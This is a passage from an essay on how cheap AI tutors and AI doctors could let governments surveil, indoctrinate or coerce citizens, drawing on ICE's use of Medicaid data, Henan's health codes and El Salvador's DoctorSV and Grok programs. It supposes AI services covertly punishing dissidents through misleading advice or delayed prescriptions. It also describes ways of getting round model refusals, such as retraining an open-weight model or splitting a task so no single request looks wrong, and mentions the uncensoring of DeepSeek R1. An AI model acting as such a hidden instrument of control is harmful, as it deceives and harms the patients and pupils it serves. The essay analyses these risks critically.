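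These participants were all adults who could hear other opinions as soon as the experiment ended. Daniel would spend hundreds of hours a year with his tutor, perhaps hearing little that contradicted it, so the effect on him could be much larger. It could also be smaller, because the tutor could influence him only if he paid attention. Most students in the Tennessee trial rarely wrote to their AI tutor, and children who ignore its math lessons will probably ignore lessons on loyalty too. No experiment has followed children through years of slanted AI teaching, so the size of the effect is unknown.

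### Services that listen

American schools already use software to read what students write on school accounts and devices. One company, Gaggle, scans documents and messages for signs of suicide, violence or drug use and alerts the school. Some administrators say the alerts have saved lives, plausibly those of students who were planning suicide. But an alert can also start a police case. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that a thirteen-year-old girl in Tennessee spent a night in jail after software flagged an offensive joke she made in a chat with classmates. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials judged that almost two thirds of nearly 1,200 flagged incidents were not a problem, including some that came from homework.

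A teacher could always overhear a conversation or open a notebook, but no school had enough staff to read everything students wrote. States had the same problem. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every sixty people.

AI makes it very cheap to monitor what people say at home. Suppose a device that listens to a patient's breathing also picks up 20,000 words of conversation a day, and a small model reads the transcript at 10 cents per million tokens. The reading would cost about $1 per household per year, or $20 million a year for 20 million households, plus the cost of turning speech into text. Even a government with very little interest in these conversations might think that was worth paying.

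Information that people give to get medical care can end up with the police. In 2025, the US government made two unannounced arrangements to use Medicaid records to find immigrants. In June, the health department gave immigration officials personal data on millions of enrollees from several states. In July, a second agreement let the Department of Homeland Security look up the home addresses and Social Security numbers of all 77 million people on Medicaid, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*.

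Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, has a tool called ELITE that draws on these records. It maps possible targets and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Fortune (2026). A clerk with access to the files could have found any one of these people, but the software lets an agent search a whole neighborhood and start with the addresses most likely to be right.

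The Associated Press, which first reported the June transfer, found that Medicaid officials had tried to stop it on legal and ethical grounds, and that their superiors gave them 54 minutes to hand over the data. The officials failed to stop the transfer, but the internal messages reached reporters, and a group of states sued. If an AI system had handled the request, there might have been no written objections to leak.

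Surveillance also makes care less useful because it keeps people away. In *ICE is using Medicaid data to find out where immigrants live*, Vollers relays a Chicago clinic's account of a patient who put off her first prenatal visit until her third trimester because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid would expose her husband to deportation. By then she had complications that earlier visits could have dealt with. Another patient refused to enroll her child, who is a US citizen.

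It's harder to say how common this is. In September 2026, James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, considered a similar dispute over records from TANF, the main cash welfare program for poor families. States predicted that frightened families would leave the program. According to RedState's *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access* (2026), Boasberg found this plausible but wanted evidence, and the states had no statements from recipients or meaningful figures.

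Citizens without work might not be able to avoid a free AI doctor, even if they feared it was monitoring them. An immigrant with a job who avoids public clinics can sometimes pay a private one in cash, but a citizen with no wage may have no other doctor. A government that wanted to watch such citizens could count on them to keep talking to the AI doctor.

### Health codes in Henan

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to board a train or enter most public buildings. A red code meant the holder might be infected and had to isolate. In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. In June, when depositors traveled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, many saw their codes turn red, although they had no known contact with the virus.

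An official inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, including hundreds who were not in Zhengzhou and had only scanned a picture of the city's code. The inquiry blamed two senior city officials for ordering the red codes on their own authority, and the city punished them and three others. People higher up may have known. In July, about a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and the authorities soon began repaying the smaller accounts.

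Several people had to carry out the order, and if any of them objected, it didn't affect the codes. Human staff are therefore an unreliable protection. The scheme failed because it was so obvious. A red screen is easy to photograph, and the depositors quickly worked out what they had in common.

A government could restrict people much less visibly through an AI doctor. On the morning of a demonstration, the AI doctor might tell Ruth that the air is bad and Daniel ought to stay indoors. This is usually sensible advice for a child with asthma, so she couldn't tell why she got it that day. Other families could get different reasons, so comparing advice would reveal very little. No government is known to have done this, but it would take no technology beyond what an AI doctor already needs.

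### Taking the service away

A government can also get obedience by threatening to stop a service. In March 2019, *The New York Times* published interviews with 16 members of Cuba's medical missions in Venezuela, who said officials had used them to win votes for President Nicolás Maduro. They described going door to door with medicine and warning patients that they would lose their care if the opposition won or if they didn't vote for the government. One doctor, Yansnier Arias, said the clinic had oxygen for a patient with heart failure who needed it, but his superiors wanted to save it until closer to the 2018 election.

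The force of such a threat depends on how much the patient would lose. If B is again the value of the service to Ruth's family and A is what she could get from the best alternative, then stopping it costs her

B − A.

The state spends $72 to give Ruth good teaching and medical advice worth $5,000 a year, which she can't get elsewhere. Each dollar it spends therefore gives it control over almost $70 worth of her welfare. The low cost makes a kind government likely to help her, but it also makes the help a very cheap way to control her. If a neighbor's computer could give her $4,000 worth of the same help, the government could deprive her of only $1,000 worth by cutting her off.

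Governments have long been able to cut off pensions, jobs and food rations. AI would let them do this to one person at a time and by small degrees. If a clerk punishes someone by striking her off a list, she'll notice, but she might never find out that an AI service had moved her to a weaker model or made her wait nine days for a prescription that other people get in two. A threat works only if people know about it, so a government that wanted to frighten everyone would make some of its punishments public.

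The public knows about the oxygen because Arias and others left the mission and talked about it. Staff can also refuse to follow orders. During the 2018 protests in Nicaragua, doctors at public hospitals treated wounded demonstrators. The government later dismissed more than a hundred health workers, many apparently for that reason, but the demonstrators had already been treated. An AI service run on the government's instructions would have turned them away, with no doctor or nurse involved who could refuse.

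AI systems might refuse too. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might. If the model in Ruth's health service were disposed this way, it might refuse to punish her for her opinions, and the same model would be running in every clinic. But the government chooses the model, so it could pick a more obedient one, retrain an open-weight one, or divide the job so that no single request looked wrong. A model instructed only to delay certain prescriptions may not have enough information to identify the purpose.

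### How far people could escape the control

Human-run schools, such as Jules Ferry's in France, have also indoctrinated children, so a biased AI tutor would not replace a neutral education. In a country where teachers already recite the official line, an AI tutor that does the same but also teaches algebra properly may be an improvement.

AI tutoring would remove the local discretion between what a ministry orders and what a child is taught. Zimmerman's American example depends on that discretion, since thousands of local districts made their own decisions. If all of them bought their AI tutors from two or three companies, a single federal rule could change every lesson in the country. To keep the variety, the government would have to let schools and parents choose, and a government with a strong motive for control would have little reason to do so.

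An AI tutor may also be hard to confine to approved subjects. A model that can explain the causes of the French Revolution has most of what it needs to discuss revolution in the student's own country, and people keep finding ways to make chatbots say forbidden things. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open weights of its R1 model, which was built to refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Within about a month, the American company Perplexity had published a retrained version that answered them. Argentina's rulers discovered that education can stop serving its intended purpose after a generation, and with AI this could happen much faster.

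But Perplexity worked outside China. A student who asks an official tutor the same question leaves a record, and fear of that record may stop her from asking long before the software blocks the question. A model that runs at home sends no record to anyone, which protects people who use it for lessons and medical advice. It would protect Ruth less if the pharmacy accepted only prescriptions from the state's AI doctor, because she would have to answer that doctor's questions to get Daniel's inhaler.

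Privacy law can keep medical care separate from surveillance, and it has partly done so in the dispute over ICE's use of Medicaid data. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked ICE from using data from the states that had sued. Starting in January 2026, he let ICE receive basic details, such as addresses, about people living in those states illegally, but no medical records and no data about citizens or legal residents. His rulings didn't protect data from the 28 states that hadn't sued.

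The government then broke the limits repeatedly. On January 7 the health department sent ICE a spreadsheet with data on millions of people, and it later admitted that it should not have shared some of that data. La Opinión's *Senadores demócratas exigen que Medicaid deje de compartir información con ICE* (2026) reports that on January 19 the department sent details of almost 6,000 refugees in Minnesota. The government called that transfer unintentional and said that ICE had deleted the file.

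The spreadsheet was harder to get back. ICE had passed it to Palantir, which operates ELITE, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, though Palantir says it has since purged the data. Chhabria paused the sharing in May, but the health department later sent ICE the same spreadsheet again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later and found that six users still had copies of the January file. Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*, which retells NPR's reporting, quotes an ICE official who could not promise that the agency had found every version. Lotshaw (2026), in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, reports that in September Chhabria was still unsure how his order should apply to people with temporary protection who came to the country as children,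 and that he told the two sides to agree on its scope.

Without the lawsuit, ICE could have used everything, and the public would probably never have learned about the spreadsheet. But the lawsuit needed states with the money and the will to sue, a judge unafraid of the government, and officials who admitted their mistakes in court. Ruth can't count on any of these in a country where idle citizens have lost their political influence. In the welfare case, Boasberg let the sharing go ahead without deciding whether it was legal, because the states hadn't shown that it would harm them.

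Rules about what a service may collect would be safer than rules about who may see the data later. If Daniel's device analyzes his breathing on the spot and sends the clinic only a nightly count of coughs, a future government can't search old recordings of his mother. El Salvador's state health app, DoctorSV, has raised similar worries about patients' data. A government would have to accept this limit at the start, while it still cared about privacy. The limit would then protect past conversations from a worse government, but not future ones, because an update could turn recording on.

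Independent audits could find some kinds of control fairly easily. An auditor could ask the tutor the same thousand questions every month, using only ordinary accounts, provided that the service can't recognize the auditor and give better answers. An auditor with access to the government's own records could also check whether people who had criticized the government waited longer for their prescriptions. Neither test is much use unless the auditor can choose the questions and publish the results. China's chatbot companies also test their models with thousands of political questions, but the state decides which answers pass.

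## El Salvador and England: governments already offering these services

El Salvador is a hard test because its president could probably neglect his citizens' schooling and health and stay in power. Since voters first elected Nayib Bukele in 2019, he has filled the constitutional court with allies, abolished the limit on presidential terms and redrawn the electoral districts in his favor, according to Internazionale's *Nayib Bukele punta tutto sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). His government has also jailed almost 2% of the population, often on mere suspicion. Yet it offers free AI-assisted medical care to everyone and free AI tutoring to a growing number of children.

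England, which has competitive elections and independent courts, is moving more slowly than El Salvador. It has promised AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils but is still developing them.

### How the Salvadoran services work

The tutoring began in ten schools in 2024, according to Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*, and later grew into a pilot in 171 public schools. Pupils there use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for mathematics, science and reading. Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports that the tutor sets exercises at each pupil's level, answers questions and repeats explanations as often as needed. A teacher stays with the class and uses the tutor's records to see who is struggling and to plan lessons. The government says it does not want to replace teachers.

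In December 2025, xAI and El Salvador's government announced that Grok would reach more than 5,000 schools and over a million pupils within two years. In September 2026, President Bukele said the program had spread to more than 1,000 schools and would be in every public school in 18 months.

El Salvador's medical service, DoctorSV, is a phone app that the government launched in November 2025 with Google and CAF, a Latin American development bank. A patient creates a record and enters her symptoms in a form. The system analyzes them and books a video call with a doctor, as Knobloch explains in *DoctorSV*. During the call, an assistant built on Google's Gemini models helps the doctor take the patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses, according to the trial registration copied by Syfrah. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can order laboratory tests or prescribe a drug. The patient then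 shows a code at a participating pharmacy and gets the drug free.

A second phase, announced in April 2026, expands the AI's role in caring for people with chronic diseases such as diabetes. It asks patients about risk factors, orders laboratory tests without waiting for a doctor, and then sends a doctor the results and a suggested diagnosis. Afterwards it reminds patients to take their medicine and alerts the doctor if they stop.

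According to the latest figures from the program's managers, DoctorSV provided 5.4 million consultations and registered two million users in its first year, in a country of about six million people (Díaz Díaz, 2026, *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador*). It now has more than 3,300 doctors, up from 1,200, and the managers put patient satisfaction at about 97%.

If these numbers are roughly right, DoctorSV is much more than a token service. Ruth could describe Daniel's nighttime symptoms to a doctor this evening and collect a free inhaler tomorrow, if the pharmacy had one.

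### Why Bukele offers them

Bukele doesn't seem to need either program to win the election due in February 2027. His approval rating is close to 90%, mostly because murders have fallen from 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 1.3 in 2025. He may want the world to remember him for reinventing a society rather than as one more Latin American strongman, according to The Economist's report on the two programs, retold in Exame (2026). When he announced the second phase of DoctorSV on national television, he said he was creating "the best health system in the world".

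El Salvador's government seems to be offering these services to gain legitimacy, even though it has little to fear from voters, which would support the cheapness argument. But ordinary politics may also play a part. In a university poll in May 2026, more than 70% of Salvadorans named economic problems as their main worry and only 2% named crime, so reducing crime, which made Bukele popular, is no longer what people most want from him.

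Prestige can also be a short-lived motive. In 2021, Bukele made El Salvador the first country to adopt bitcoin as legal tender. Few people used it, and the country withdrew that status in early 2025 under pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The human rights organization Cristosal puts the cost at $329 million, according to MercoPress' *Bukele bets on Google to build "world's best health system"* (2026). Being first was a large part of bitcoin's appeal, and the same is true of these programs. By the time most people were idle, AI tutors would be about as ordinary as school libraries, so a ruler would earn little admiration for providing them, though he might still look bad if he took them away.

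The government and its lenders give other reasons. CAF's *El Salvador launches DoctorSV, a pioneering digital health system in the world* (2025) praises the country for building universal care "without compromising public finances", with shorter waits and no need to travel. Officials say about three million Salvadorans have a chronic disease, but only six in ten people with high blood pressure and one in ten with kidney disease know they have it. Many who start treatment abandon it. An AI system that checks on each patient every week could prevent strokes and kidney failure, which would also save the state money. This is a strong argument, since few health services have enough staff to phone every patient who misses a blood test.

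The World Bank (2026) argues that AI can adapt school lessons to each child and help teachers and officials make better decisions. It pays out its loan only as the government achieves agreed results, such as progress in learning and effective use of the technology. This gives the government an incentive to do more than provide access to the technology, though the strength of that incentive depends on how demanding the targets are.

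### What the programs cost

El Salvador's legislature approved $576 million in loans for the school program and the second phase of DoctorSV, with no real debate. The World Bank is lending $501 million for schools, and CAF is lending about $75 million for DoctorSV. The whole school program will cost $1,065 million, according to Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*. If it serves a million pupils for five years, it will cost about $213 per pupil per year, more than three times the $64 cost of a year of lessons from a cheap AI model. The money also has to cover teaching materials, tests, devices and internet connections.

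The full cost is unclear. xAI has not published the terms of its contract. Google's seven-year agreement commits the government to spending at least $500 million, but it also covers other public services, and its details are secret.

Doctors may well be DoctorSV's largest running cost. If each of the 3,300 cost $20,000 a year, together they would cost $66 million, or about $12 for each of the 5.4 million consultations. That is 80 times the 15 cents that a difficult diagnosis cost with Microsoft's AI. At that rate, CAF's loan would pay the doctors for little more than a year. Iván Solano, who heads the country's medical association, says in BBC Mundo's *Somos un experimento social* that the money is a loan rather than a saving.

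A free medical service also has to buy, store and deliver drugs, and that work can benefit people close to power. Alvarado and Reyes (2026) report in *Bukele's Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment* that a pharmacy chain run by Erick Vega won a contract in May to store and dispense DoctorSV's medicines. Vega has worked with Bukele since 2012, and Bukele is godfather to one of his sons. The state hospital in charge accepted bids for only three and a half hours, though fourteen companies bid. Vega did not answer the reporters' questions. Contracts like this one could give influential people a selfish reason to keep a free service going, but they could also make the service more expensive than necessary.

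In August, Bukele announced plans to spend over $3 billion on education, which LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) puts at 8% of the country's economic output. That implies an annual output of about $37.5 billion, so the $576 million in loans is roughly 1.5% of a year's output. El Salvador therefore shows what a ruler with a fairly strong motive will do at moderate cost, which doesn't directly test the cheapness argument.

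### How good the services are

In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the international test for 15-year-olds that individual schools can use. Their results were comparable to the German and Swedish averages on the main test in 2022. The World Bank called this surprising and encouraging, and said the results show that substantial improvement is possible even in the short term, though it acknowledged that they don't describe the whole school system (EFE, *Presidente salvadoreño destaca evaluación de plan piloto con IA en escuelas públicas*, 2026).

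The tutors can't have caused most of this. In 2022, El Salvador's average in mathematics was 343 points and Germany's was 475. The OECD, which runs the test, treats 20 points as roughly a year's learning, so the gap is more than six years. The pilot had been running in the 171 schools for little more than one year. The pupils who took the test were volunteers, about seven per school, and were probably well ahead of the average Salvadoran pupil before they used an AI tutor.

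Bukele has conceded part of this. In Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), he says that the results are not a national average and that there is a selection effect, because the government chose schools with suitable buildings, internet access and staff willing to try the new model. He replies that the state can give other schools the same things by repairing them, connecting them to the internet and training their teachers. That is a reasonable defense of the whole reform, but it makes the AI only one part of it. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026), which is sympathetic to the government, likewise lists teacher training, new materials and support for principals, along with AI tools from two other companies.

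Better teacher attendance could account for some of whatever the pilot achieved. Attendance rose from 76% to 97%, according to San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola*. If those figures are right, pupils had about 28% more lessons with a teacher present, which could improve their results even without computers.

National scores can't yet be used to separate these causes. *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that El Salvador gained 12 points in science, three in mathematics and two in reading between 2022 and 2025, while scores fell in many other countries. But the pilot covered only about 3% of public schools. The next national results, due in 2029, will be more informative, but every school should have the tutors by then, leaving no schools without them for comparison.

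Nobody independent has evaluated DoctorSV. The paper in *The Lancet* that officials and reporters often mention is actually a letter in a sister journal, *The Lancet Regional Health – Americas*. In *Nationwide implementation of AI-assisted telemedicine in El Salvador*, Aslibekyan, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) call the program "a replicable model" for places with few resources. Three of them know the program well but are not neutral judges of it. Manuel Bello is DoctorSV's director, and Stella Aslibekyan and Edgardo von Euw presented its second phase on television beside Bukele.

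According to MedPath, a randomized trial assigns DoctorSV's doctors to work with or without the AI assistant, and an independent panel then judges the accuracy of their diagnoses from anonymized notes. The trial is registered as *AI Telemedicine Support for Primary Care Physicians in El Salvador*, with a planned 180 participants and completion in August 2026. Its sponsor is Hospital El Salvador, the state hospital that runs DoctorSV. The trial can show whether the assistant helps doctors reach the right diagnosis, but not whether patients get healthier or are better off than they were with the clinics they used before.

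El Salvador's government dismissed about 7,700 health workers in 2025, including doctors and nurses, largely to cut spending as the IMF required. Alvarado and Reyes describe DoctorSV as one of the government's main ways of replacing them. Many Salvadorans are therefore in the same position as the town that lost its nurse when the AI doctor arrived.

Doctors elsewhere in the public system describe severe shortages. Rafael Aguirre, a hospital physician and union leader, told BBC Mundo that as many as 80 patients at a time wait for an operating room and that some people with diabetes have to buy their own syringes. Patients who need a colostomy bag get one every two days, though each should be worn for no more than about four hours. An app can't fix these shortages, but Solano accepts that it can relieve crowded clinics and that it solves some people's problems immediately. One user, Andrea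 Vargas, said she felt terrible one day and got free tests and a prescription through the app.

Working conditions at DoctorSV may also affect care. In October 2026, a health campaign group relayed complaints from DoctorSV doctors about verbal abuse, shortened breaks and threats not to renew their contracts. Doctors who fear for their jobs may find it harder to spend extra time on a difficult case or to tell a supervisor that the AI's advice was wrong.

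### Who controls the tutor and the records

Bukele runs both programs from the presidential palace. An education ministry official said the ministry's staff now have little access to the pilot schools. This arrangement may well explain how the programs grew so fast, because a small team with the president's backing can ignore a slow ministry. It also removes people who might have noticed problems or objected to an improper order.

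Patients' records are the more immediate worry. Google told BBC Mundo that the data "belong to the client", presumably to reassure patients that Google won't exploit them. But the client is the Salvadoran government, which many of its critics fear at least as much as Google. Global Voices (2026) reports that people complained in 2021 about the state's bitcoin app using their personal data without permission, that hackers broke into government systems several times in 2024, and that journalists have been tracked with the spyware Pegasus. Valencia argues in the opinion article *El Salvador Embarks on a Perilous A.I. Experiment* that patients' consent means little when the contract is a state secret and one man makes the decisions.

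None of these critics cites a case of officials using a DoctorSV consultation or a Grok lesson against anyone. The government already jails people on slight evidence, so it may not need medical records to find suspects. The danger is that it could use those records later and outsiders would have no good way to find out.

A million children could also receive slanted lessons from the Grok tutor because of a decision or mistake at a company in another country, even if Bukele never asked for them. In 2025, xAI had to take down posts in which Grok appeared to praise Hitler, according to Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025).

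### England's slower plan

In January 2026, England's Department for Education announced that AI tutoring tools would be available to schools by the end of 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Teachers are to help design the tools, and schools are to test them before the national release. The government says the tools will supplement classroom teaching and give poorer children some of the individual help that richer families buy from private tutors.

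A year before the deadline, the tools are still being developed and tested, so nobody knows yet how well they teach. The closest evidence from England is the four-week trial of Medly, whose result was promising but preliminary. The government's tools will have to hold the attention of children who are behind, and children like that in Tennessee mostly ignored the AI.

England's recent history fits the claim that price matters. From 2020 to 2024, the government subsidized human tutors through the National Tutoring Programme, which cost roughly £1 billion. It then let the subsidy end, although many pupils still needed help. The AI plan came less than two years later. At the $75 an hour used earlier, 15 hours of human tutoring for each of 450,000 pupils would cost about $506 million. A full school year with the cheapest AI tutor would cost about $29 million, plus the cost of building and testing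 the tools. The lower price may not be the only reason the government promised AI tutors after it stopped subsidizing human ones, because an election brought a different party to power in between.

Bukele's program went from 171 schools to more than 1,000 within about three months of the June test, while England plans to test its tutor before expanding. As a result, some children in England who could have used a tutor in 2026 will have left school before it arrives. But if the tutor turns out to be useless or harmful, the delay will have protected hundreds of thousands of pupils from it.

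English schools will monitor pupils too. Under the department's safety standards for AI products, software should alert staff when a child looks for harmful material, much as Gaggle does in American schools. England has a data protection regulator, courts and a hostile press that can object if a government uses those alerts for something else, but the monitoring would work in much the same way under a government without these checks.

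### Why neither country settles the question

Both governments still need their people to work. When the World Bank approved its loan, El Salvador's finance minister, Jerson Posada, said that investing in education was a direct investment in the "employability of the next generation". The bank also promised skills that would lead to more productive jobs. Without those jobs, much of the official case for the loan would disappear. The state also has to repay the money, mostly from taxes on workers and on what they buy with their wages. A lender might be less willing to finance schools in a country whose pupils would never earn anything, unless the government had another source of income.

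England's ministers likewise expect disadvantaged pupils to get better exam results, then better jobs, and to pay more tax. The pupils' parents can also vote the government out. Salvadorans can vote too, and although Bukele has changed the political system in his own favor, he really is popular and works hard to stay popular. DoctorSV treats people who are too old or too ill to work. A government interested only in labor would have little reason to treat them, but these patients and their children can vote.

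Bukele's example suggests that a ruler can want admiration even when he is almost certain to keep power. But he has never governed a country whose six million people paid no taxes, staffed no army and had no effective vote, so his example can't show how he would treat them.
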